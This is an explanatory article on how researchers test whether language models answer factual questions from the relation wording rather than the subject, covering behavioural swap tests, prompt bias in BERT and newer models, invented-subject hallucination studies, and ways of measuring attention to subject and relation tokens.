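# Shortcut learning in factual recall: attention to the relation instead of the subject

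## Facts, attention and the suspected shortcut

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Given "The capital of Poland is", a competent model assigns the highest probability to "Warsaw". Researchers call this factual recall. The answer isn't in the prompt, so it has to come from the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

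Work on recall usually treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Poland, capital of, Warsaw). Some papers call the relation the predicate, and the object the attribute or the answer. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) use a "formatting function" to turn a triple into text, so a plain statement and a question with its answer can express the same fact. Some facts need more than a triple. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) point out that "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single right ending without a year, and they add the date as a fourth element. Capitals are convenient examples because they rarely change.

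To name the capital of Poland, a model needs both the subject, "Poland", and the relation, "capital of". The subject alone could also lead to Polish or the złoty, and the relation alone to Paris, Tokyo or Canberra. The correct answer, Warsaw, is associated with both. The suspected shortcut is that models sometimes neglect the subject and answer from the relation, producing another country's capital.

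### How information moves through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each word of "The capital of Poland is" makes one token, the prompt has five positions, and the model makes its prediction at the last one, "is". Information about Poland must reach that position to affect the answer.

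Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that appear most often in this research. A layer adds to the vector and does not replace it. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update, with some normalisation left out, as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

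where $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of that layer's attention heads, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can take the final vector apart and estimate how much each component contributed to "Warsaw". After the last layer the model converts the vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives probabilities.

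Attention is the only part of the network that carries information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. To update the last position $N$, the head compares the query there with the key at every position up to and including $N$:

$$A_{N,j} = \frac{\exp(q_N \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le N} \exp(q_N \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

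Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $A_{N,j}$ is the attention weight that the head gives position $j$. The weights sum to 1, so more weight on "capital" leaves less for "Poland". The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{N,j} v_j$ to the residual stream at the last position, where $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ and $W_O$ is a matrix learned in training.

Elhage and colleagues point out that queries and keys determine where a head reads, while values and $W_O$ determine what it transfers. A weight of 0.6 on "Poland" sets the share of Poland's value vector that passes through, but not what that vector contains or whether it favours "Warsaw".

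The MLP works within a single position. It typically projects the vector into a much larger space, applies a nonlinear function, projects the result back and adds it to the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often retrieving facts.

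After the first layer, the vector at a position describes more than that position's token. In "The capital of Poland is", the word "Poland" follows "capital", so its vector can already carry the information that the text is about a capital. In "Poland's capital is", the vector at "capital" can pick up information about Poland. An attention weight therefore identifies a position, but the information there may have come from other positions.

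### The standard account of recall

Most later work starts from the three-step account of Geva and colleagues, who arrived at it largely by blocking attention between chosen positions and seeing how much worse the prediction became.

In the early layers, MLPs add attributes of the subject to the vector at its last token. By the middle of the network, the vector above "Poland" encodes many things connected with the country, most of them irrelevant to the prompt. Meanwhile, information about the relation reaches the last position, where the vector above "is" comes to represent something like a request for a capital. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position read the subject's vector and extract the attribute that matches the relation. Geva and colleagues saw this kind of extraction in about 70% of the predictions they examined.

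Newer models also use the relation before the subject. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) studied four of them on prompts such as "The capital of France is" and found that the relation begins to control the output at the last position 10 to 16 layers before the subject does. So for much of the computation, the last position holds a state that means roughly "some capital". The relation shortcut would occur if the network never got much beyond that state.

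Later studies dispute how the last step works. For questions with several right answers, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) reports that attention mainly copies the subject to the last position, where MLPs promote the answers. For facts learned in finetuning (a shorter round of training after the main one), *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) locates part of the retrieval in the MLPs of the final layers. In both accounts, recall still depends on the subject.

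Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that some attention heads add support for many capitals at once, and for roughly the same ones whichever country the prompt names. Other heads extract attributes of the subject, and the model gives the right answer because both kinds of head support it. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, treat such additive mechanisms as a refinement of the standard picture. If that is right, support from the relation alone is a normal part of successful recall, so finding it in a model is not evidence of a fault. The fault would be that the subject adds too little support, relative to the relation, to single out its own capital.

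Geva and colleagues based the standard account only on prompts that the model completed correctly, so their three steps describe successful recall. A model could use those steps for Poland but a quite different process for a country that its training text rarely mentioned.

### What counts as a shortcut

The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on pasture but miss them on a beach, because grass was a reliable sign of a cow in its training pictures. The paper also describes a network trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned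 the locations, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to chance when the shapes swapped places.

When test pictures resemble training pictures, a rule based on location and a rule based on shape give the same answers, so test scores can't show which rule a model has learned. Finding out requires test cases where the two rules give different answers. Language models can have the same problem. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current models rely on spurious correlations between a text's syntax and its subject area.

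Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), distinguish two shortcuts in factual recall, following Elazar and colleagues' *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022). In a subject-object shortcut, the model predicts an object that often occurs with the subject, regardless of what the relation means. For example, it predicts "Warsaw" when the prompt is about Poland's currency. In a relation-object shortcut, the model predicts an object that often occurs with the wording of the relation, regardless of the subject. This second type is the relation shortcut, in which the model answers from the relation alone, or nearly so, with an object that is common for that relation. Ghosal and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "actor" to a question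 about somebody's occupation.

The relation shortcut fits the definition of Geirhos and colleagues somewhat awkwardly. Grass predicts cows in most photographs, but a model that answered "Paris" for every country's capital would be right about one country in nearly two hundred, and any ordinary test would expose it. The rule does better where a few objects cover most subjects, as with occupations or native languages. Even then, it looks more like a fallback than a full substitute for recall. Falling back this way can be reasonable, since "actor" may be the best available guess if the weights hold nothing about a person. Ghosal and colleagues argue for a more troubling possibility, that a model gives the generic answer even though its weights link the subject to the right one.

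### Three claims under one name

Saying that a model "ignores the subject" can mean at least three things. It can be a claim about behaviour (the answer stays the same when the subject changes), about attention (the last position gives little weight to the subject's tokens), or about information (little about the subject reaches the prediction by any route). Authors often move from one claim to another, but each can be true while the other two are false. Three imaginary models show how, each given "The capital of Poland is" and then the same prompt with "Japan" in place of "Poland".

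| The claim that holds | Weight on the subject | What arrives about the subject | Answer for Poland | Answer for Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer does not depend on the subject | 0.6 | Its capital, but too faintly to win | Paris | Paris |
| The attention weight is small | 0.1 | Its capital, strongly | Warsaw | Tokyo |
| Little subject information arrives | 0.6 | Its continent only | Paris | Beijing |

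In the model that answers "Paris" to both prompts, attention to the subject is high and affects the model's output probabilities. It might, for example, raise the probability of "Warsaw" from 1% to 30%, but if the relation has already put "Paris" at 40%, the top answer does not change. An experimenter who recorded only the top answer, and not the probabilities, would miss this large effect and conclude that the subject had none.

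The model with a weight of only 0.1 recalls both capitals because a strong signal can be enough even at a small weight. If Poland's value vector at full weight would add 50 points to the logit of "Warsaw", a tenth of it still adds 5. Since softmax exponentiates, those 5 points multiply the odds of "Warsaw" against any other token by about 150. Small weights are common anyway, because the first token of a prompt often takes much of the attention regardless of what it is (an attention sink). Information about the subject can also reach a head indirectly. In "Poland's capital is", an early layer can move information about Poland to the word "capital", so a later head that appears to read the relation also picks up the subject. Chughtai and colleagues report signs of this in real models, where heads often drew extra support for the correct answer from the relation's tokens.

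The model that answers "Paris" and "Beijing" has a high attention weight, and its answer varies with the subject. But it uses only the subject's continent, naming a prominent capital from that part of the world. A test that swapped Poland for Japan would pass this model as sensitive to the subject. Swapping Poland for Hungary would reveal the problem, because the model would answer "Paris" for both.

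The claims are partly linked, because the answer cannot vary with the subject if no information about the subject reaches the last position. The link is closer in a single-layer transformer, where no earlier layer can have moved information about Poland to another token. The subject can then affect the answer only through the attention weight on it, so its contribution approaches zero as that weight does. The mathematical arguments for the relation shortcut, in Ghosal and colleagues and in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026), concern one-layer models. In such models, a low weight on the subject comes close to showing that the subject contributes little to the answer, but in a network of thirty layers it is a clue that needs checking. Niwa and colleagues likewise caution that a head can change how much it reads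 from the subject without affecting the answer.

### Why the difference matters

If a model's answer does not depend on the subject, it will sometimes be right by luck. Yang and colleagues found this problem in questions that chain two facts together, such as one asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which a model might give only because it is a frequent answer to questions about countries. They judged 85% of an earlier set of such questions open to some kind of shortcut, so accuracy on a set like that overstates how much a model recalls.

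The remedy depends on which claim is true. If the model's weights contain no link from Poland to Warsaw, the model needs to learn the fact. If the link exists but attention passes on too little of it, teaching it more facts may not help, but changing how the model distributes its attention might.

The difference also affects how one interprets a model's failure to follow its prompt. For example, a prompt might begin with the statement that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and end with "The capital of Poland is". A model that skips the subject may also miss the new information about it, so the relation shortcut is a candidate explanation when models disregard their prompts. A wrong answer of "Paris" would fit the shortcut, but "Warsaw" would suggest that the model used the subject and followed its training over the prompt. If the prompt were about France instead of Poland, "Paris" would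 fit both explanations, and the answer alone could not distinguish them.

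## Behavioural tests: does the answer depend on the subject?

The most direct test for the relation shortcut needs no access to a model's internals. An experimenter keeps the wording of the relation fixed, changes or removes the subject, and compares the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. If the probabilities barely change, the model's answer depends little on the subject.

### Swapping and removing the subject

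Suppose a model gives the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Paris | London | Warsaw | Tokyo | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of the country is | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| The capital of Poland is | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The capital of Japan is | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

The first prompt names no country, so its row shows what the model predicts from the relation alone. The distance between this row and a country's row measures the effect of naming that country. A common distance measure is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows with nothing in common. Japan's row is 0.80 away from the first row, and Poland's is only 0.18 away. The top answer for Poland is still "Paris", the same as when the prompt names no country.

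Naming Poland made "Warsaw" ten times as likely, and naming Japan made "Tokyo" 17 times as likely, which is not a much bigger increase. "Warsaw" failed to become the top answer mainly because it started at 2%. If it had started at 5%, as "Tokyo" did, a tenfold increase would have been enough.

The preference in the first row is an example of prompt bias, in which the wording of the prompt favours certain answers regardless of the subject. A wrong answer can therefore result from the subject having too little influence, a strong prompt bias or both.

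### Prompt bias in early models

The history of these tests begins with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), which introduced a fill-in-the-blank test of facts called LAMA. The paper mainly tested BERT, a masked language model, which reads the text on both sides of a blank and predicts the missing word. It concluded that BERT's large version held relational knowledge comparable to that in a database that standard software had extracted from text.

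Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, disputed this. They blanked out the subject as well as the answer, so that BERT had to complete a sentence saying only, for example, that somebody was born somewhere. In more than half of the 41 relations, BERT's probabilities for the missing answer had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of its answers when the subjects were present.

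They also wrote a second set of questions about the same relations, in which every object was the right answer equally often. On average, a relation's five most common right answers covered 48% of its questions in LAMA but less than 8% in the new set. BERT's answers changed little. The five it gave most often covered 58% of the questions in LAMA and 52% in the new set. Its accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

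Prompt bias can look like knowledge. When Cao and colleagues tested recall of where people had worked, the prompt "used to work in" scored 11%. The prompt "was born in" expresses a different relation but scored 40%, because it biased predictions towards places that happened to match the test answers.

Cao and colleagues describe BERT's method as guided guessing, with a moderate influence from the subject. A model that ignored the subject completely would give the same answer to every question with the same wording, but BERT's most frequent answer covered only 27% of the new questions. Always naming the most common object would have scored less than 2% on these questions, so BERT was getting some useful information from the subject.

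### Guessing from the name

BERT's answers depended partly on how the subject's name was spelled. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report in *E-BERT* that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name.

To see how much such guesses contributed to BERT's score on LAMA, they first removed questions whose answer was in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. This eliminated 81% of the questions about manufacturers. Then they asked BERT which language, city or country each part of a person's name was common in, and removed the question if the right answer was among BERT's top three. The accuracy of the smaller BERT model fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and 20.2% after the second.

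A control makes it unlikely that the remaining questions were simply harder. In one variant, Poerner and colleagues replaced the name in the prompt with a vector that stood for the person or thing named. This variant scored 29.1% on the full test and 28.2% on the reduced one.

A name-based guess differs from the relation shortcut because it uses the subject, if only superficially. Like the imaginary model that used only a country's continent, it can pass a simple swap test, so detecting it requires two subjects with similar names but different answers. The problem also affects later research. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) judged that 510 of 1,209 facts in a set often used to study recall probably reflect names, prompt bias or similar cues.

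Name cues can also impair recall. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and linked surnames to attributes such as birthplace. The surname determined the attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise they drew it at random. They then trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on texts about some of these people. As $\rho$ rose, the models recalled facts about people in the training texts less accurately and were less likely to decline questions about people who were not in them. Larger models did no better.

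### Words that keep company in the training text

*Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* looks for the source of such preferences in the training text. Elazar and colleagues tested for the relation shortcut, the subject-object shortcut, and exact match, in which a model repeats the object from a sentence it saw in training.

The researchers compared matched cases because retraining a model on altered text was too expensive. For the relation shortcut, they kept the subject and wording fixed and took the two objects that appear most often with that wording. They then measured how many percentage points more often the model predicted the first object than the second, adjusting for whether the complete sentence appeared in training. They estimated the other two effects in a similar way.

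| Model | Exact match | Object common with the relation's wording | Object common with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 2.95 | 12.42 | 18.54 |
| BERT-large | 4.14 | 9.27 | 19.81 |
| 25 more BERT-base models (mean) | 3.73 | 9.12 | 17.83 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.89 | 6.47 | 16.52 |
| RoBERTa-base (retrained) | 5.39 | 16.62 | 5.83 |

All of these are masked language models. In BERT and its relative ALBERT, the relation shortcut appears but is weaker than the tendency to name whatever usually appears with the subject. In RoBERTa, the relation shortcut is stronger. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may be because RoBERTa lacks an extra training task about pairs of sentences, but it was the only model they tested without that task.

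The averages don't show how much the effects differed between relations. Across the 25 BERT models, the effect of the relation's wording was about 50 points for membership of an organisation and for musical genre, but 0.02 for citizenship. For capitals it was 0.41, compared with 57.64 for the subject. BERT therefore hardly used the shortcut for capitals, the relation most often chosen to illustrate it, although these prompts named the city and asked for the country, the reverse of the Poland example.

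The effects were close to zero in models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and this supports the link to training text. The weak point is the assumption, which Elazar and colleagues call untestable, that they accounted for everything that influences both the word counts and the predictions.

A similar pattern appears in newer models. Wang, Dong and colleagues put factual questions to GPT-5 and three other models, and counted how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. The more often they appeared together, the more confident and consistent the models were, even when they were wrong. Here too, the models' tendency to give a particular answer comes at least partly from the subject.

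### Subjects that do not exist

Asking a chatbot about an invented subject tests the same thing as deleting the subject from the question, but the question sounds more natural. The model's weights hold no facts about an invented subject, so if the model answers instead of declining, it must rely on the relation or on the form of the name.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, did this for 15 relations, with 200 invented subjects each. Asked which country "Tedoso Hall" is in, for example, a model answered the United States. Some relations drew far more of these inventions than others, and the study links the difference to how simply a model represents the relation. For each relation, Lu and colleagues took real facts and fitted a single formula

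$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r$$

where $s$ is the model's internal vector for the subject, $\hat{o}$ is the predicted vector for the object, and the matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are the same for every subject. They then measured how much closer the formula came to the true object's vector than the subject's vector had been to begin with, using facts they had held back from the fitting. A relation with a large improvement counts as highly linear. Across the relations, linearity had a correlation of between 0.58 and 0.84 with the rate of invented answers, depending on the model.

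A plausible reason is that the formula accepts any vector, even that of a meaningless name, and returns something in the region where countries or constellations lie. The term $b_r$ does not depend on the subject, so where it dominates, the formula amounts to the relation shortcut. However, nobody has shown that the models invent answers this way. Relations with only a few common answers may be easier to fit and easier to guess. When Lu and colleagues adjusted for the effective number of different answers, the contribution of linearity was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09), although it remained significant after five other adjustments of this kind.

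For real subjects, the models answered more accurately on the more linear relations, so linearity isn't simply a defect. The guessing also depended heavily on instructions. Qwen2.5-7B invented answers to 87% of the questions when told to answer in a single short phrase, but to none when told to say "I don't know" if it did not know.

The models in that study were mostly small. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested 23 models, including recent ones from Google, on invented terms and names assembled from pieces of real ones. When asked whether such a thing existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly agreed 6% to 9% of the time. When asked where it was discovered or took place, the model gave an answer about 27% of the time. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, did somewhat better, at 19% to 22%. Larger models did not always do better. When asked about places for invented events and works, the 32-billion-parameter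 version of Qwen 3 made up answers 43% of the time, compared with 16% for the 14-billion version.

Jung and Gonen counted every answer that was not a refusal, whether or not it was generic, so these rates do not measure the relation shortcut. Many of the names also contain hints. A model that places the non-existent "Polish Amarante municipal election" in Poland is guessing from the name. But the results probably carry over to obscure real subjects, since the models' refusal rates for invented things correlated much more strongly with their rates for rare things (0.78) than with their rates for common ones (0.31).

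Large models differ widely in how often they guess instead of declining to answer. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of specialist knowledge, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered 16% correctly but gave wrong answers to only 26% of the rest. Thinking, where a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, has mixed effects on how often it declines. *HalluHard* (2026) found that with thinking, GPT-5.2 declined more often, especially on niche questions, while DeepSeek's models declined less often.

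### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Tests with invented subjects show only what a model does when it has nothing to recall, but Ghosal and colleagues were worried about facts that are stored in its weights.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, show that recent models often fail to recall facts they have stored. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer appears. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked four short questions without the passage, two of them in reverse, with the original subject as the answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but, without thinking, failed to recall 26% to 34%.

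Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model usually completed the passage or answered a question placed after it, but as recalled only if the model usually got all four short questions right. The passage might also help a model work out an answer it had not memorised, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

The differences between kinds of fact are harder to explain away. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and recalled 84.6% of those it had stored. For the least visited pages, it had stored 94.5% and recalled 63.3% of those. Reversed questions were also harder than the others for nearly all the models, but not in multiple-choice form. Rewording the questions made no significant difference, unlike with BERT, but some of the rewordings that helped BERT changed the meaning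 and these did not.

Thinking let models designed for it produce 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of those they had not stored. This suggests that thinking mostly helps them recall stored facts.

Especially for rare subjects, a plain question often fails to elicit a fact that a fuller prompt can. We would expect this if the subject's contribution were too weak to outweigh competing answers. But Calderon and colleagues graded answers only as right or wrong, which does not show whether the wrong answers are objects that are common for the relation, as the relation shortcut predicts. Under the shortcut, a model that misses a rare capital would name a common answer such as Paris rather than another city in the same country.

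### What an answer leaves open

Even a complete record of the probabilities would not show how a model processes the subject. Of the three imaginary models described earlier, only the one with the smallest attention weight on the subject got both capitals right.

The same wrong answer can also have different causes. If a model answers "Paris" for an obscure country, the early layers may have added too little information to the country's vector, or attention may have passed on too little of it. Telling these apart requires looking inside the network, where attention weights are the easiest thing to measure.

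## How attention to subject and relation is measured, and what it shows

Anyone who can run a model on their own computer can record its attention weights, because the model computes them for every prompt. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, though, each token of the prompt receives 1,024 separate weights from the last position. To claim that the model attends more to the relation than to the subject, a researcher has to reduce thousands of weights to two numbers, and the method they choose can determine which number is larger.

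### From thousands of weights to two numbers

The researcher first marks which tokens in the prompt belong to the subject and which to the relation. They then run the prompt, take each head's attention weights from the last position to the marked tokens, and combine these weights over tokens, heads and layers.

It is hard to decide which tokens express the relation, and studies do it differently. In "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", Niwa and colleagues mark only "played" as the relation. The word "for" also helps to express it, but they treat it separately because it is the last token, and they leave out "In" and the comma. Geva and colleagues counted every token as part of the relation except the subject tokens and the last token. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which studies recall in several languages, marks the relation's words by hand.

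Suppose that a tokenizer splits "Burkina Faso" into three tokens, and that one head distributes its attention from the last position as follows. (These weights are invented, as are those in the other worked examples below.)

| The | capital | of | Burk | ina | Faso | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Five reasonable ways of comparing the subject with the relation give these results for the same head:

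| Method | Subject | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over "Burkina Faso" and over "capital of" | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Mean over the same tokens | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Sum, with only "capital" as the relation | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Last token of the subject against "capital" | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Sum, with "The capital of" as the relation | 0.18 | 0.68 |

Summing attention over a name's tokens tends to favour long names, since each extra token adds some weight. Averaging favours short names when most of the weight falls on the last token, where information about the subject collects. For example, if "Poland" is one token with a weight of 0.18 and "Burkina Faso" is three tokens with a total weight of 0.18, the two names score the same under a sum, but "Poland" scores three times as high under a mean.

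One solution is to sum the attention over tokens and correct for length. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) measured the share of the last position's attention that fell on a claim in the prompt, averaged over all heads and layers. They then used a regression to check that their result did not simply reflect the number of tokens in the claim. Another option is to use the scores that a head computes before the softmax. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, by Franco and Crovella, defines a token's "relative attention" as its score minus the average score of the other available tokens, so it is positive whenever the token gets more than an even share of the weight.

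Averaging over heads and layers can also hide changes in individual heads. If ten heads out of 1,024 cut their weight on the subject from 0.6 to 0.1, the overall average falls by only about 0.005, even though recall might depend on those ten. Changes in different heads can cancel, too. Suppose one head gives "Poland" a weight of 0.5 when the prompt is about the capital and 0.1 when it is about the currency, while another head does the reverse. The average of the two heads is 0.3 for both prompts.

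Niwa and colleagues found this kind of redistribution in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each layer, they calculated how attention to the subject's last token was divided among the heads. Changing the relation altered this division far more than changing the year did. If the relation works partly by selecting which heads attend to the subject, some of its influence will appear as attention to the subject, and averaging over heads will hide it.

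### The first token

In the Burkina Faso example, half of the weight falls on "The", which has nothing to do with the country. Real models behave similarly. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that in a typical prompt to the largest Llama 3.1 model (405 billion parameters), almost 80% of the attention goes to the first token, which marks the beginning of the text.

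An attention sink like this lets a head have almost no effect when no token is relevant, even though its attention weights must sum to 1. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that becomes active when the preceding token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, whose value vector has the smallest norm in the example they plotted, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

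Some researchers argue that attention sinks are useful because they limit how much the tokens' information mixes as it passes through many layers. When they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt, the other positions changed much more if the start marker had been removed. If they are right, sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and their measurements agree. A large model can therefore show less attention to the subject than a small one merely because its sink is stronger.

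In GPT-2, the attention sink depends on position, not on the word that occupies it. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) found that in texts of 40 tokens, later tokens gave an average of 56% of their attention to the first position across layers 4 to 11. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token to represent its position. The average dropped to 2% when they gave the first token the position vector of the second, but stayed at 56% when they erased the first token's word vector.

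The sink can therefore inflate the attention measured for whichever part of the fact comes first. If a prompt to GPT-2 begins with "Poland's capital is" and has no start marker, "Poland" is in the sink's position and receives a large weight, as any other word there would. If the prompt is "The capital of Poland is" and the researcher counts all the words before the subject as the relation, the sink's weight is counted as attention to the relation. This is why the relation reached 0.68 in the last row of the table. Putting a start marker before the prompt and leaving it out of both counts avoids the problem in many models, though Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks arise differently across architectures.

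Removing the sink afterwards, by dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1, can change which of the subject and the relation gets more attention on average. Suppose that one head gives the first token 0.90, the subject 0.09 and the relation 0.01, and another gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. The plain averages are about 0.20 for the subject and 0.31 for the relation. After rescaling, they are about 0.62 and 0.38, because the first head, which is nearly idle, now counts as much as the second.

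### How much a weight delivers

A better correction takes account of what each token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output as a sum with one term per token:

$$y_N = \sum_j A_{N,j}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x_j) = W_O v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ and $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, so $f(x_j)$ is what the head would add to the last position if it gave that token all its attention. The size of the token's actual contribution is the length, or norm, of its term, $A_{N,j}\,\lVert f(x_j)\rVert$. Consider a head that processes "The capital of Poland is":

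| Token | Weight | Length of $f(x_j)$ | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| capital | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| of | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Poland | 0.10 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| is | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |

The relation ("capital of") gets more attention weight than the subject, 0.25 compared with 0.10. Measured by vector length, however, the subject contributes more, 0.60 compared with at most 0.45 for the relation. The relation reaches 0.45 only if the vectors for "capital" and "of" point in the same direction.

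Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length of $f(x)$ in BERT typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, which is too little to make the two measures disagree when the weights differ by 2.5 to 1. In the most variable head, however, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, about as wide a range as in the example.

Attention weight and actual contribution differed most for special tokens and punctuation. BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates two passages, but the marker's transformed vectors are short. Across its occurrences, weight and vector length had a correlation of −0.69. The marker therefore contributed little, as expected of an attention sink.

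Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). The wording of a relation includes many very common words, such as "of" and "is", while the subject is usually a rarer name. If the models in recall research resemble BERT in this respect, weights alone overstate the relation's contribution.

To get one number for a whole layer, researchers add up the vectors from all heads before measuring the length. For a set of subject tokens $S$ and layer $\ell$, the measure is

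$$c_S^{\ell} = \Big\lVert \sum_{j \in S} \sum_h A_{N,j}^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h} v_j^{\ell,h} \Big\rVert$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. Popovič and Färber use the same sum for the subject's last token, both head by head and in total. The order of operations matters. If one head adds 0.6 in some direction and another adds 0.5 in the opposite direction, the length of the sum is 0.1, whereas adding the two lengths would give 1.1.

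The norm still doesn't show whether a contribution helps. A long vector from "Poland" might support "Warsaw", "Kraków" or the word "Polish". Telling these apart requires a method such as direct logit attribution, which measures how much a contribution supports particular next tokens.

### What a token has already taken in

Both measures attribute each contribution to a position, but some of the information at that position may have come from earlier positions. How much could have come from them depends on word order.

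Most of this research uses models in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The capital of Poland is", "capital" comes before "Poland", so at each layer its vector would be the same if the country were Japan. A head that attends to "capital" therefore gets information only about the relation from that token.

In "Poland's capital is", "capital" may have picked up information about Poland. A head that puts 0.7 of its weight on "capital" and 0.1 on "Poland" might get most of its information about Poland from "capital". The same weights in "The capital of Poland is" would be better evidence that the head relies on the relation.

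Even with the favourable word order, later heads can get information about the subject indirectly. The last token, "is", comes after everything else in both prompts, so an early layer can move information about Poland there, and later heads can then get it by attending to the last position itself. Low attention to the subject in the upper layers might therefore mean only that the information has already been moved.

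Experiments suggest that this kind of mixing affects recall. Many subjects in standard test sets have several tokens, and information about them gathers at the last one. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeated causal tracing, which restores single internal states after corrupting the subject, with single-token subjects. In every model, restoring the state at the relation token directly after the subject had a larger effect than in the earlier tracing. The paper's explanation is that a single token leaves too little room for the information to accumulate, so the model continues accumulating it at the next position. If so, attention to that relation token is partly attention to information about the subject.

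A researcher can test for mixing by replacing Poland with Japan and measuring how much the value vector at "capital" changes. The vector cannot change in "The capital of Poland is", where "capital" comes before the country. A large change in "Poland's capital is" would show that attention to "capital" also picks up information about the subject.

### Can attention explain a prediction?

Researchers disputed the reliability of attention weights before most research on factual recall was done. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that read a text in both directions and then use a single attention layer to produce an answer, such as whether a film review is positive. They reasoned that if attention explains the answer, words with high weights should also matter by other measures, and different weights should lead to different answers.

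Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights correlate with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word, and whether very different weights would change the prediction. Neither held consistently. The rank correlation between weights and gradients was about 0.37 for film reviews and around 0.1 for classifying newsgroup messages. In one negative review, the model had focused on the word "waste", but a very different set of weights, with the emphasis on "was", gave practically the same prediction.

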